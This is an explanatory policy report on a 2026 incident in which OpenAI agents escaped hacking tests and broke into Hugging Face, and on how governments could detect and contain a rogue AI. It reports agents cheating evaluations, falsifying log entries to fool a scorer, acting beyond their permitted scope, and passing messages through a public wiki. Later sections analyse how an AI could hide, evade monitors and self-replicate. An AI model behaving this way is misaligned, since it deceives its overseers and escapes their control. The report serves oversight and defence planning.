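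The 19 July alert that led OpenAI to its agents came from later test runs, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and not from the break-in at Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its agents to the break-in. In its first public statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This fits the 19 July alert, but Hugging Face had found and ended the break-in by 13 July.

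The two companies identified the attacker by comparing evidence that neither had made public. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so an outside investigator with access to that evidence might have reached OpenAI sooner. But the investigator would still have needed OpenAI's files to confirm the link.

The clean-up shows how hard it is to verify that an AI is gone, even for the company that owns the machines. OpenAI controlled its data centres, had a list of its models and needed no warrant, but it still found another version of the model to shut down six days after staff had reported the main shutdown complete. Clean-up is also harder if other capable agents can find what an attack leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model had found keys and code left by the earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access.

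In a statement quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026), OpenAI said its newer monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for. CyberScoop reports that under new rules, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and the work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it.

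Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards, its investigation or its plans for preventing another incident, so the dates after 13 July come mainly from OpenAI. However, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, confirmed to Reuters that the companies discussed the agents' role around 20 July.

Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read some 1,300 very long transcripts of the agents' work. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, apparently to test on a small scale a way of fooling the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records.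 Whether they do matters to any investigator who has to rely on a developer's logs.

### What the FBI and other agencies did

Hugging Face said in its 16 July announcement that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. According to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI told it about the agents' role. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies", but didn't respond when Reuters asked what they were.

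The companies' documents support the main order of events. Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July, and OpenAI says it recognised the agents as its own on 20 July. Reuters placed the companies' first contact about the hack around 20 July, but OpenAI says it enquired as a customer on 17 July. Only the unnamed sources identify the FBI as the agency that Hugging Face called.

Less is known about what the FBI did next. It declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. The bureau may have done work it hasn't disclosed, but neither Hugging Face's announcement nor OpenAI's account of its initial response credits a government agency with finding, tracing or stopping the agents. The outside help OpenAI describes came from private firms such as the security company CrowdStrike. Law enforcement had a report of an attack by an unidentified AI for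 at least four days before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

In May, two months before the incident, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had played a secondary role in the government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and to similar models. An industry source said that staff cuts had left companies unsure whom to share warnings with. The sources were unnamed, and their accounts don't show what the agency did in July.

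The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident. It disclosed on 4 August that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests. According to a letter to OpenAI from the US congressman Casar (2026), the agents had engaged with real outside accounts and services, which their task didn't require. Government experts had also failed to keep a model's actions inside the test, even though they knew it was good at hacking.

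American officials became more visible once the danger had passed, mostly as investigators of OpenAI. In a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry in September. Senator Blumenthal (2026) sent the company questions and argued for his bill to require independent audits.

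These officials were trying to get information that only OpenAI had. In a second letter, Casar called OpenAI's 31 August reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs he had asked for. A government trying to stop an active rogue AI would need such records within hours.

### Other escapes

Outsiders kept finding more of the agents' activity. The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, traced malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, to OpenAI's agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned that their AI was responsible only after the group had found the activity. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents had also used a dormant German wiki as a message board and that OpenAI stayed quiet about it for weeks. Two days after that report, researchers said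 the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Later in September, OpenAI disclosed six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a system for reporting them.

The volunteers could do this work because the agents had left traces in public places. This is encouraging because detection need not depend entirely on the developer. But the known cases are the ones easiest for outsiders to find. They don't show what share of escapes went undetected, and an AI that wanted to stay hidden would avoid posting its messages on a public wiki.

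Anthropic's models also got into the live systems of three organisations during hacking tests, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) wrote in *AI Gone Rogue* in early August. CyberScoop reported that the company disclosed a fourth break-in in September. Across the major developers, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

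### Agents that OpenAI could switch off

People disagree about whether to call such agents rogue. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objected that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions. OpenAI had asked for complex attacks. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions also told each agent to use only the flaw specified in its task, and the agents discussed this limit at length while looking for ways round it. They were pursuing an assigned goal, but they used means that OpenAI had forbidden, on systems where it had not given them permission to act.

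Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that AI will escape human control, changed some of their views after the incidents. According to The Indian Express, they acknowledged that companies had applied basic controls less well than the two had expected and that agents had become better at exploiting weak controls. They still saw no loss of control, because the agents were working on tasks that people had given them, people could intervene, and there was little evidence that the agents had lasting goals of their own. One of the METR investigators was more worried and called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last, in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

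Narayanan and Kapoor's reading fits what happened in July. The agents were trying to pass a test, and their models ran on OpenAI's machines, where the company could stop them once it understood what they were doing. Some agents took part in experiments that ended their own runs, to gather information for the others. This is evidence against each agent having a strong drive to survive. The same behaviour would make a hostile group harder to deter, because its members would accept being shut down if the group gained from it.

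We can learn more from the escapes about detecting a rogue AI than about removing one. OpenAI's agents overloaded a server, sent tens of thousands of messages and wrote down their plans, yet OpenAI took eleven days after their escape on 9 July to connect them with an attack that had made the news. A quieter AI would probably have gone undetected for longer. The shutdowns between 23 and 29 July would not have affected a copy of the weights on someone else's computer.

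## Would security services notice an AI that was hiding?

An AI in hiding would need computers, electricity, money and an internet connection, and using any of these leaves records, though governments hold few of them. OpenAI had all its own logs and still took eleven days to recognise its noisy agents, so a security service without such logs would probably need help from a developer, cloud company, bank or victim to find a quiet agent.

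### Who holds the evidence

The developer's logs are the most detailed evidence. They record what each agent did and often the reasoning it wrote beforehand. An agency normally sees them only if the developer offers them, a reporting law applies or a court orders their release. They also cover only what happens on the developer's machines. If an AI's weights were copied elsewhere, the logs might show the transfer but would not show what the copy did next. Open-weight models may have no central logs at all, and Somani and colleagues warn that people can modify such models with little oversight.

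Cloud companies know who rents their chips, how the customer pays and how much data goes in and out. They don't usually examine what the customer runs, so a rogue AI renting a server could look much like a start-up. American investigators can get basic customer records with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant to read the contents of an account, so they must already suspect the account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report those who train large models. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the proposed rule might not have led to a report on a rogue AI that was only running.

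Governments receive payment records more routinely. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury within 30 days, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. They file more than four million of these reports a year, so a report about an AI's account could easily go unread. Most cryptocurrency transfers are public, but the ledger shows account numbers, not names.

Intelligence agencies are better placed to monitor network traffic themselves than other signs of a hidden AI. The National Security Agency collects foreign communications, but American law generally stops it from targeting people inside the United States without a court order. An AI on a rented server in Virginia might therefore be harder for the agency to watch than one in a hostile country. The FBI could investigate the Virginia server, but it would first have to identify it. Encryption also hides the content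 of most traffic, leaving only who connected to whom, when, and how much data they exchanged.

Otherwise, governments depend on someone noticing something and reporting it. A company that finds an intruder has the evidence on its own machines, and a person whom an AI had hired or deceived might go to the police. Agencies can also look for public evidence without a warrant. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) suggested monitoring online forums, as counter-terrorism services do, and watching for unusually rapid purchases of AI hardware.

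### How long human intruders stay hidden

Human hackers who work for governments offer the best available comparison, because they too try to stay unnoticed inside other people's computers.

By September 2019, Russian intelligence officers had broken into SolarWinds, a Texan company whose software helps organisations manage their networks. From March 2020 the company unknowingly sent out an update containing the Russians' code. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the hackers exploited their access to about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The Justice Department noticed strange traffic from a SolarWinds server in May 2020, but its investigators didn't find the cause. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation only in December, some 15 months after the first break-in, while investigating a theft of its hacking tools. The government's system for detecting intrusions on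 civilian agencies' networks had missed it. The hackers also ran part of the operation from servers inside the United States, where the National Security Agency has less freedom to monitor activity.

The Chinese state group Volt Typhoon stayed hidden for longer. Microsoft exposed it in May 2023, and American agencies reported in February 2024 that it had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included power, water, transport and communications companies. The group mostly used administrative tools already on the machines, so its activity looked like that of ordinary staff. Government intelligence did help in this case. The FBI alerted a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, though the intruders had already been inside for more than 300 days.

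These were exceptional operations, and most intruders are found much sooner. In break-ins investigated by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, the median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs with foreign companies under false identities. An AI that wanted to earn money quietly might take remote jobs in much the same way, and it wouldn't need to break into anything.

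Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) also found that victims discovered the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, outsiders warned them in 34 per cent, and the attackers announced themselves in 14 per cent, usually to demand a ransom. A hidden AI would have no reason to announce itself.

The true figures for skilled intruders are probably worse. The statistics count only break-ins that have been found, so undiscovered ones can't lengthen the median. Late discovery also makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. Mandiant found that intruders using one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, stayed for an average of 393 days, whereas many organisations delete their logs after 90. If a rogue AI had spent a year on a company's network, investigators might find it and still be unable to tell how it got in or where else it had gone.

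### What would give an AI away, and what would hide it

An AI that tried to grow would become easier to find. Ten thousand modern AI chips, with their cooling, use more than 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. Few sites can supply that much power, and their owners would want to know who was using it. But a single server that could run one or a few copies of the AI might draw only about ten kilowatts, which is normal in a commercial data centre.

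Extra copies would also mean extra chances of discovery. Suppose that defenders have a 1 per cent chance of noticing any given copy in a month, independently of the others. They would then have the following chance of noticing at least one of 100 copies:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

With ten copies the chance is about 10 per cent. Copies of one model also tend to write similar code and make similar mistakes, so finding one might help defenders recognise the others. An AI could reduce these risks by staying small and doing little, but it would then gather money and chips more slowly, giving the authorities more time.

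In other ways an AI would be harder to find than a human gang. Investigators often identify hackers by their working hours, their language or their boasts to friends. Intelligence services also learn from informants and defectors. An AI has no regular working hours, and it has no colleagues who could inform on it unless it recruits people. Automated behaviour would not be suspicious in itself, because companies already use agents that log in to accounts, rent servers and move files all night.

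Studying a model in the laboratory might not show a service what signs to look for either. Somani and colleagues point out that models may behave differently in tests than in use.

### Asking the developers

Since governments might not find a hidden AI on their own, several proposals would have developers tell them more. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues examined how the US government would learn of an AI emergency. In their hypothetical scenario, a company's AI has started to speed up the company's research tenfold. Tests suggest the AI will soon be able to deceive its overseers and copy itself to an outside data centre. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to call.

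The information could get lost at two points. It might never leave the company, because President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to share the results of their safety tests but not worrying behaviour that they noticed in other ways. Or it might reach a junior official who didn't know where to send it, or a senior one who didn't see why it mattered. To prevent this, Wasil and colleagues recommended:

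- regular interviews, for example monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers
- a hotline whose staff could recognise an AI emergency
- government auditors working inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants
- an office for AI emergencies that could alert the president's advisers.

Regular interviews with employees might have helped in 2026. Some OpenAI employees knew about the agents' message board around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a monthly interview would have fallen between the two. But an employee would have had to think the board worth mentioning. Employees also can't report what an AI has hidden from everyone at the company.

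President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, ending the federal duties that Wasil and colleagues wanted to strengthen. California has since adopted some of their ideas in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report dangers, and it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers submit these summaries and their incident reports through a confidential channel, which the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The law doesn't provide for resident inspectors or routine interviews.

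It can also be hard to tell which developers SB 53 covers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its stricter duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026), only xAI and OpenAI were publicly known to have trained such a model as of January 2026, and of the two, only OpenAI met the revenue test.

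### What developers must report, and how soon

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March aligned New York's RAISE Act closely with California's law and gave New York's financial regulator the power to write detailed rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports.

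| | What a developer must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Death or injury caused by loss of control or by theft of, or tampering with, weights; other catastrophic harm; certain cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | The same | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2027 |
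| **European Union, AI Act and code of practice** | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights; under the code, also serious cyber breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | Under the code: 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

The length of a reporting deadline matters less than what starts it. A deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident can't help before then. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended on 13 July. If the incident had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August.

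The American laws have a larger gap. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI laws, treats the theft or copying of weights, or loss of control, as a reportable incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an AI copied itself to a foreign server and hurt nobody, its developer might have no duty to tell California, even though that is when a security service would most want to know. The European code covers a model that copies out its own weights even if nobody is hurt. However, the report goes to the European Commission, and an American or British agency would learn of it only if the Commission passed it on.

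One category of incident in the American laws doesn't require actual harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered whether the attack on Hugging Face qualified. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but doubted that so little damage showed a higher risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. They also objected to the rule's logic, because a report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer may need to investigate for weeks to find out whether a model deceived it.

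The state agreed that the attack fell outside the law. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Sixteen days later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had falsified some entries in the records of their work. This strengthens the case for deception, though the question of catastrophic risk remains. The law's deception category is also easy to overlook. The hearing's briefing paper, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the law as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception.

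*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), treats SB 53 as a first step and says California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. OpenAI has also asked the state to expand the law's safeguards, according to an August report by Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

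Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone gets hurt. They would allow more time for many incidents, including ones like the July attack, so that engineers could deal with the problem first. The extra time makes sense if the reports are meant to help lawmakers learn, but it suits containment less well, because nobody can tell on the first day whether an escape will turn out to be minor. For urgent cases, they do suggest that the developer send a bare notice at once and the details later.

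### Reasons to keep quiet

A developer that finds a rogue agent has reasons not to report it. The news could bring lawsuits, alarm customers and investors, and show competitors or criminals where the developer's defences are weak. Arnold and Llerena add that when disclosure is voluntary, the companies that reveal the most also attract the most scrutiny.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November under a law against unfair business practices. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the July attack one of 80 known incidents, and OpenAI complained that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had found. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reported Bonta's complaint that the company had failed to give detailed information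 on dozens of the other incidents. The lawsuit may lead developers to run safer tests, but it could also lead them to keep fewer records. A law that protected companies from some penalties if they reported incidents promptly would give them less reason to do that, but it would also let some negligent companies off lightly.

A military or intelligence project could be even more secretive. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Outside researchers couldn't inspect the project's systems, and employees who went to the press with concerns could go to prison. Even other security agencies might not be allowed to know the project existed. But secret projects often run on networks that aren't connected to the internet, and their guards already watch for people smuggling out data. An AI might find it harder to escape from such a project, but if it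 escaped, fewer people would be able to recognise it.

Agencies also withhold information from one another. By March 2000 the CIA had learned that a known member of al-Qaeda had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI began looking for him only in late August 2001, less than three weeks before he helped to hijack one of the planes on September 11. Reports about AI could likewise fail to reach the agencies that need them. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives that state's regulator similar discretion. In California, at least, the reports go to a cybersecurity centre that already works with federal agencies.

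### Too many alarms

Better reporting would create a different problem, because most warnings would be false. Criminals and foreign governments already use AI agents to break into computers, and an attack by a rogue AI could look the same to the victim. Broad definitions would produce more false warnings. Stix and colleagues quote a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that would count an AI as out of control if it "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which describes many ordinary faults.

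Suppose that AI agents carry out 100,000 attacks in a year and that rogue AIs are behind ten of them. People are directing the other 99,990. A security service has a test that correctly flags 90 per cent of the rogue cases and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag nine rogue cases and about 1,000 ordinary crimes:

share of alerts that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9 per cent

Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real, even though the test is good. If there had been only one rogue attack that year, about one alert in 1,100 would be real. These inputs are invented, but the result would be similar for any test that made mistakes more often than rogue AIs appeared.

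The workload is manageable. If each alert took one investigator a week, about 23 people could deal with all of them in a year. Deciding what to do before an alert is resolved is harder. No minister would shut down a data centre over a warning that was 99 per cent likely to be wrong, and staff who had closed hundreds of false cases might close a real one too.

A second test would help much more if it used a different kind of evidence. Investigators might trace the money to see whether it reached a person, or ask developers whether the activity matched one of their models. If this test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, about eight real cases and ten false ones would remain. After a third such test, there would be about seven real cases and probably no false ones, but the service would have dismissed nearly three of the ten rogue attacks.

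A hidden AI could invalidate this calculation by imitating a criminal gang, since an imitation that passed one check might well pass the others. Checks are more likely to be independent if they use records from different sources, such as a bank and a developer. An agency that could get records from only one source might have a thousand weak suspicions and no quick way to tell which nine were real.

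## How fast could a rogue AI spread, and could governments act in time?

The faster a rogue AI multiplies, the less time an agency has to sort through weak suspicions. In laboratory tests, AI agents have broken into servers and set up working copies of models there in about an hour. No such case is known outside a laboratory. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) writes that AI agents have already broken in and broken out, but treats full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near.

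### What each new copy needs

To run somewhere new, an AI has to move its weights there, find suitable chips, pay for them or steal their use, and then avoid being removed.

Moving the weights is the easiest part of spreading. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model of about 119 gigabytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in 16 minutes, and a model ten times as large in just over two and a half hours.

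Chips are scarcer. The same model needs two high-end GPUs, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, while smaller models can run on a single older GPU for $1 to $2 an hour. An AI that stole computing power would pay nothing, but few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to spreading this way is probably finding such servers that an AI could reach and break into.

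An AI that rented its chips would have to earn money quickly. Running one copy on two GPUs costs $600 to $960 for five days. For the number of copies to double in that time, each would have to earn roughly twice that amount to pay for itself and a second copy. The AI would also have to pass the cloud companies' identity checks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists those checks among the main obstacles models still face, along with realistic security and the difficulty of keeping a copy running.

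METR considered these obstacles in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) and found none decisive. It estimated that AI agents with 5 per cent of the market for one type of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It expected basic identity checks to be fairly easy to pass, and said agents could also buy gaming GPUs, which it put at about 10 per cent of the computing power then available for running models. After talking to specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities. These estimates were for a future AI, since no model in 2024 could have done all this. Fraud income on that scale would cover the cost of running 2,560 copies on two rented GPUs each, which is about $110 million to $180 million a year.

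### What the experiments found

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first well-known experiments, described in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They told two systems built on open-weight models to replicate themselves, and then did not intervene. One succeeded in five trials out of ten and the other in nine. The task was much easier than an escape, because the AI already had access to the machine and didn't have to pay for it or hide. In one failed trial, the AI identified its own model as a possible obstacle to the new copy and shut that model down.

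Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then tested 32 AI systems, ten times each. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of them copied themselves at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The systems were again copying themselves to machines they could already use.

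The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested the skills an AI would need to spread, including buying computing power and passing identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 such tests. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 per cent. They were better at getting money and computers than at installing copies on those computers and keeping access to them, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

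Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade added the break-in in May 2026. Their agents had to find a security flaw in a server, take control of the server, and install a model that answered questions. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of trials, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The best open-weight model succeeded in 33 per cent. In one run, that model copied itself from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention.

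In the trials behind the 81 per cent figure, Opus 4.6 was installing a weaker open-weight model, because it can't access its own weights. The rates exclude trials in which a model refused the task. With refusals included, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 72 per cent of trials, and the 119-gigabyte model's rate fell from 19 per cent to 7. A rogue AI would presumably not refuse, so the higher figures are the better guide to ability. But the researchers had planted an easy flaw in each server, removed the usual defences, supplied the GPUs and told the agent which machine to attack.

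Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be easy to notice, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. This is a good objection for an ordinary office network, but it is weaker for the data centres where most suitable chips are, because engineers there move large models every day.

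A second experiment gives a better idea of speed, because the AI had to find its own way through a network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that used an open-weight model to choose its attacks. Across 15 seven-day runs in an isolated network of 33 machines, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. Fewer than half of its attempts to take over a machine worked, but other copies kept trying. It also read published security advisories and used them to break into machines through flaws made public after its model's training had ended.

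Every machine in that network had at least one flaw, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm gained only about three machines a day. Growth was roughly steady at first, then slowed as the easy targets ran out. Palisade's public simulator, by contrast, produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, which means doubling about every 53 minutes, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. But the simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, and its makers call the result an upper limit. Another 12 hours at that pace would produce 169 million copies, far more than the world's AI chips could run.

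Neither experiment tested whether copies could survive for weeks while someone tried to remove them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed disagreed. The paper covers models only up to mid-2025, so the experiments of 2026 might have changed the rating. It also argues that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. For example, a fully realistic test of whether an AI could spread across the internet would require letting one try.

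An AI's ability to spread does not show that it would do so unprompted. In 2025, Pan and colleagues reported cases where a system working on something else learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself. But Air and colleagues note that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. They add that OpenAI no longer makes a model's release depend on this ability, and that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards.

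### A simple model of growth and removal

Suppose an escaped AI has ten copies running and their number doubles at a constant rate:

copies = starting copies × 2^(time ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Start | Day 20 | Day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 10 | 160 | 2,560 |
| 20 days | 10 | 20 | 40 |

A government that took 40 days to act would face 2,560 copies if growth were fast, but only 40 if growth were slow, few enough that investigators might trace them one by one.

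Now suppose that the authorities remove a fixed share of the copies in each doubling period:

copies after one period = copies before × 2 × (1 − share removed)

The number of copies falls only if the authorities remove more than half of them in each doubling period. If they remove 40 per cent, the population still grows by a fifth per period, while removing 60 per cent shrinks it by a fifth. To hold the number steady, they would have to find and shut down about 13 per cent of all copies every day if the AI doubles every five days, or 3.4 per cent if it doubles every 20 days.

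Even a campaign that removed copies faster than the AI could replace them might take months. If it removed 60 per cent of copies every five days, a campaign that started with 160 copies would need nearly four months to get below one copy. If it started 20 days later, with 2,560 copies, it would need about six months. At a removal rate of 90 per cent, the campaign that started with 160 copies would take 20 days.

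Assuming that the authorities remove a fixed share of copies is also optimistic, because it means their capacity grows with the problem. If they could instead remove a fixed 100 copies every five days, starting on day 15, with 80 copies, would let them finish within 15 days. If they started five days later, with 160 copies, the number would rise to 220, then 340, then 580, and they would never catch up.

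### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is copies that the authorities don't know about. Removals have to be measured as a share of all copies, including those nobody has found. If investigators know of 60 per cent of the copies and remove 80 per cent of those, the campaign would look successful in their records. But they would have removed only 48 per cent of the total, and the population would still be growing.

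Dormant copies are even harder to count, because they use no chips and send no messages. Gruetzemacher describes a hidden program that watches the news and restarts the AI once governments relax their restrictions. Such an AI would count as finished under the formula, but it would return knowing more about how the authorities had responded.

The model also assumes that the AI doesn't get better at hiding. Grey and Segerie expect that it will, because the copies that survive a search will tend to be the ones that hide best. If there are 160 copies and the authorities remove 60 per cent in the first period, but that share falls by five percentage points each period, the population drops to about 115, stays there for one period and then grows again. An early decline would therefore be poor evidence that a campaign would succeed.

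Other omitted factors would help the authorities. Steady doubling needs a steady supply of money and vulnerable machines, and Guan and colleagues' worm began to run short within a week. Only the infected machines with GPUs could run the model, and the rest had to send queries to them. Removing the few machines with GPUs might disable many more, as long as the others couldn't reach another copy of the model. Containing an AI of that kind would take less work than the number of infected machines suggests.

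### How long governments take

Past cyber emergencies show that governments can do some things within a day and that others take months.

| Emergency | Within a day | Much later |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry worm, May 2017 | England's health service declared a major incident | The United States formally blamed North Korea after seven months |
| SolarWinds, December 2020 | The US cybersecurity agency ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the software | The United States formally named Russia's foreign intelligence service after four months |
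| Microsoft Exchange email servers, March 2021 | The same agency ordered civilian federal agencies to patch or disconnect their servers | The Justice Department announced after six weeks that the FBI had removed intruders' access from hundreds of other computers |

The quick measures were ones that an official already had the power to order and that didn't require knowing who the attacker was. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could tell civilian agencies to disconnect SolarWinds' software on the night the news broke because it had standing authority over their networks. But cleaning up other people's email servers required a court's permission. An escaped AI would mostly be on machines that, like those servers, are outside the government's standing authority.

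Politics can add further delay. Criminals attacked Costa Rica's government computers in April 2022, and the country declared a national emergency three weeks later, on the day a new president took office. Sometimes people outside government act first. A British security researcher stopped most of WannaCry's spread within hours by registering a web address that turned out to work as an off switch.

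These response times are counted from when somebody announces the problem, but an AI would already have been spreading. If it stayed hidden for 14 days, the median for intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, ten copies that doubled every five days would have become about 70. By the next day, there would be 80. If the authorities took six weeks to act, as in the Exchange case, there would be more than 23,000. With a doubling time of 20 days, there would be only about 70 after those six weeks. An ordinary legal process might therefore be quick enough if the AI spread slowly, but if it spread fast, governments would only have time to use powers they already had. If it spread as fast as in Palisade's simulator, even an order on the same day would be too late.

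### Deciding in advance

Governments could respond faster if they made some decisions beforehand. Legislators or leaders could authorize a named official to order a shutdown without first asking a minister or a court. Or they could set up a circuit breaker, a shutdown measure agreed in advance that triggers automatically or with minimal deliberation. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too far, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range.

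Colonial Pipeline's response to a ransomware attack in 2021 shows that delegating authority can make a response both fast and expensive. The company had given its staff the power to stop work in an emergency. An employee found the ransom note at about five in the morning, and staff shut down the whole pipeline in little more than an hour. The shutdown lasted five days and was very expensive, although the criminals had never reached the pipeline's controls. The staff couldn't have known that at the time, so their decision was reasonable.

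An automatic system would make such mistakes more often, because real cases are so rare. Whether it is worth having depends on how the two possible errors compare:

act at once if (chance the alarm is real × harm from delay) > (chance it is false × cost of a needless shutdown)

In the earlier example of a good test for rogue AI attacks, nine alerts were real and about 1,000 were false. Acting at once on every alert would make sense only if delay in a real case did more than 111 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. Freezing a customer's account for an hour could easily meet that standard, but closing a large data centre probably wouldn't. A second, independent test would leave eight real alerts and ten false ones, lowering the required ratio to 1.25. Taking a few hours to confirm an alert can therefore justify much stronger action, provided the AI isn't doubling every hour.

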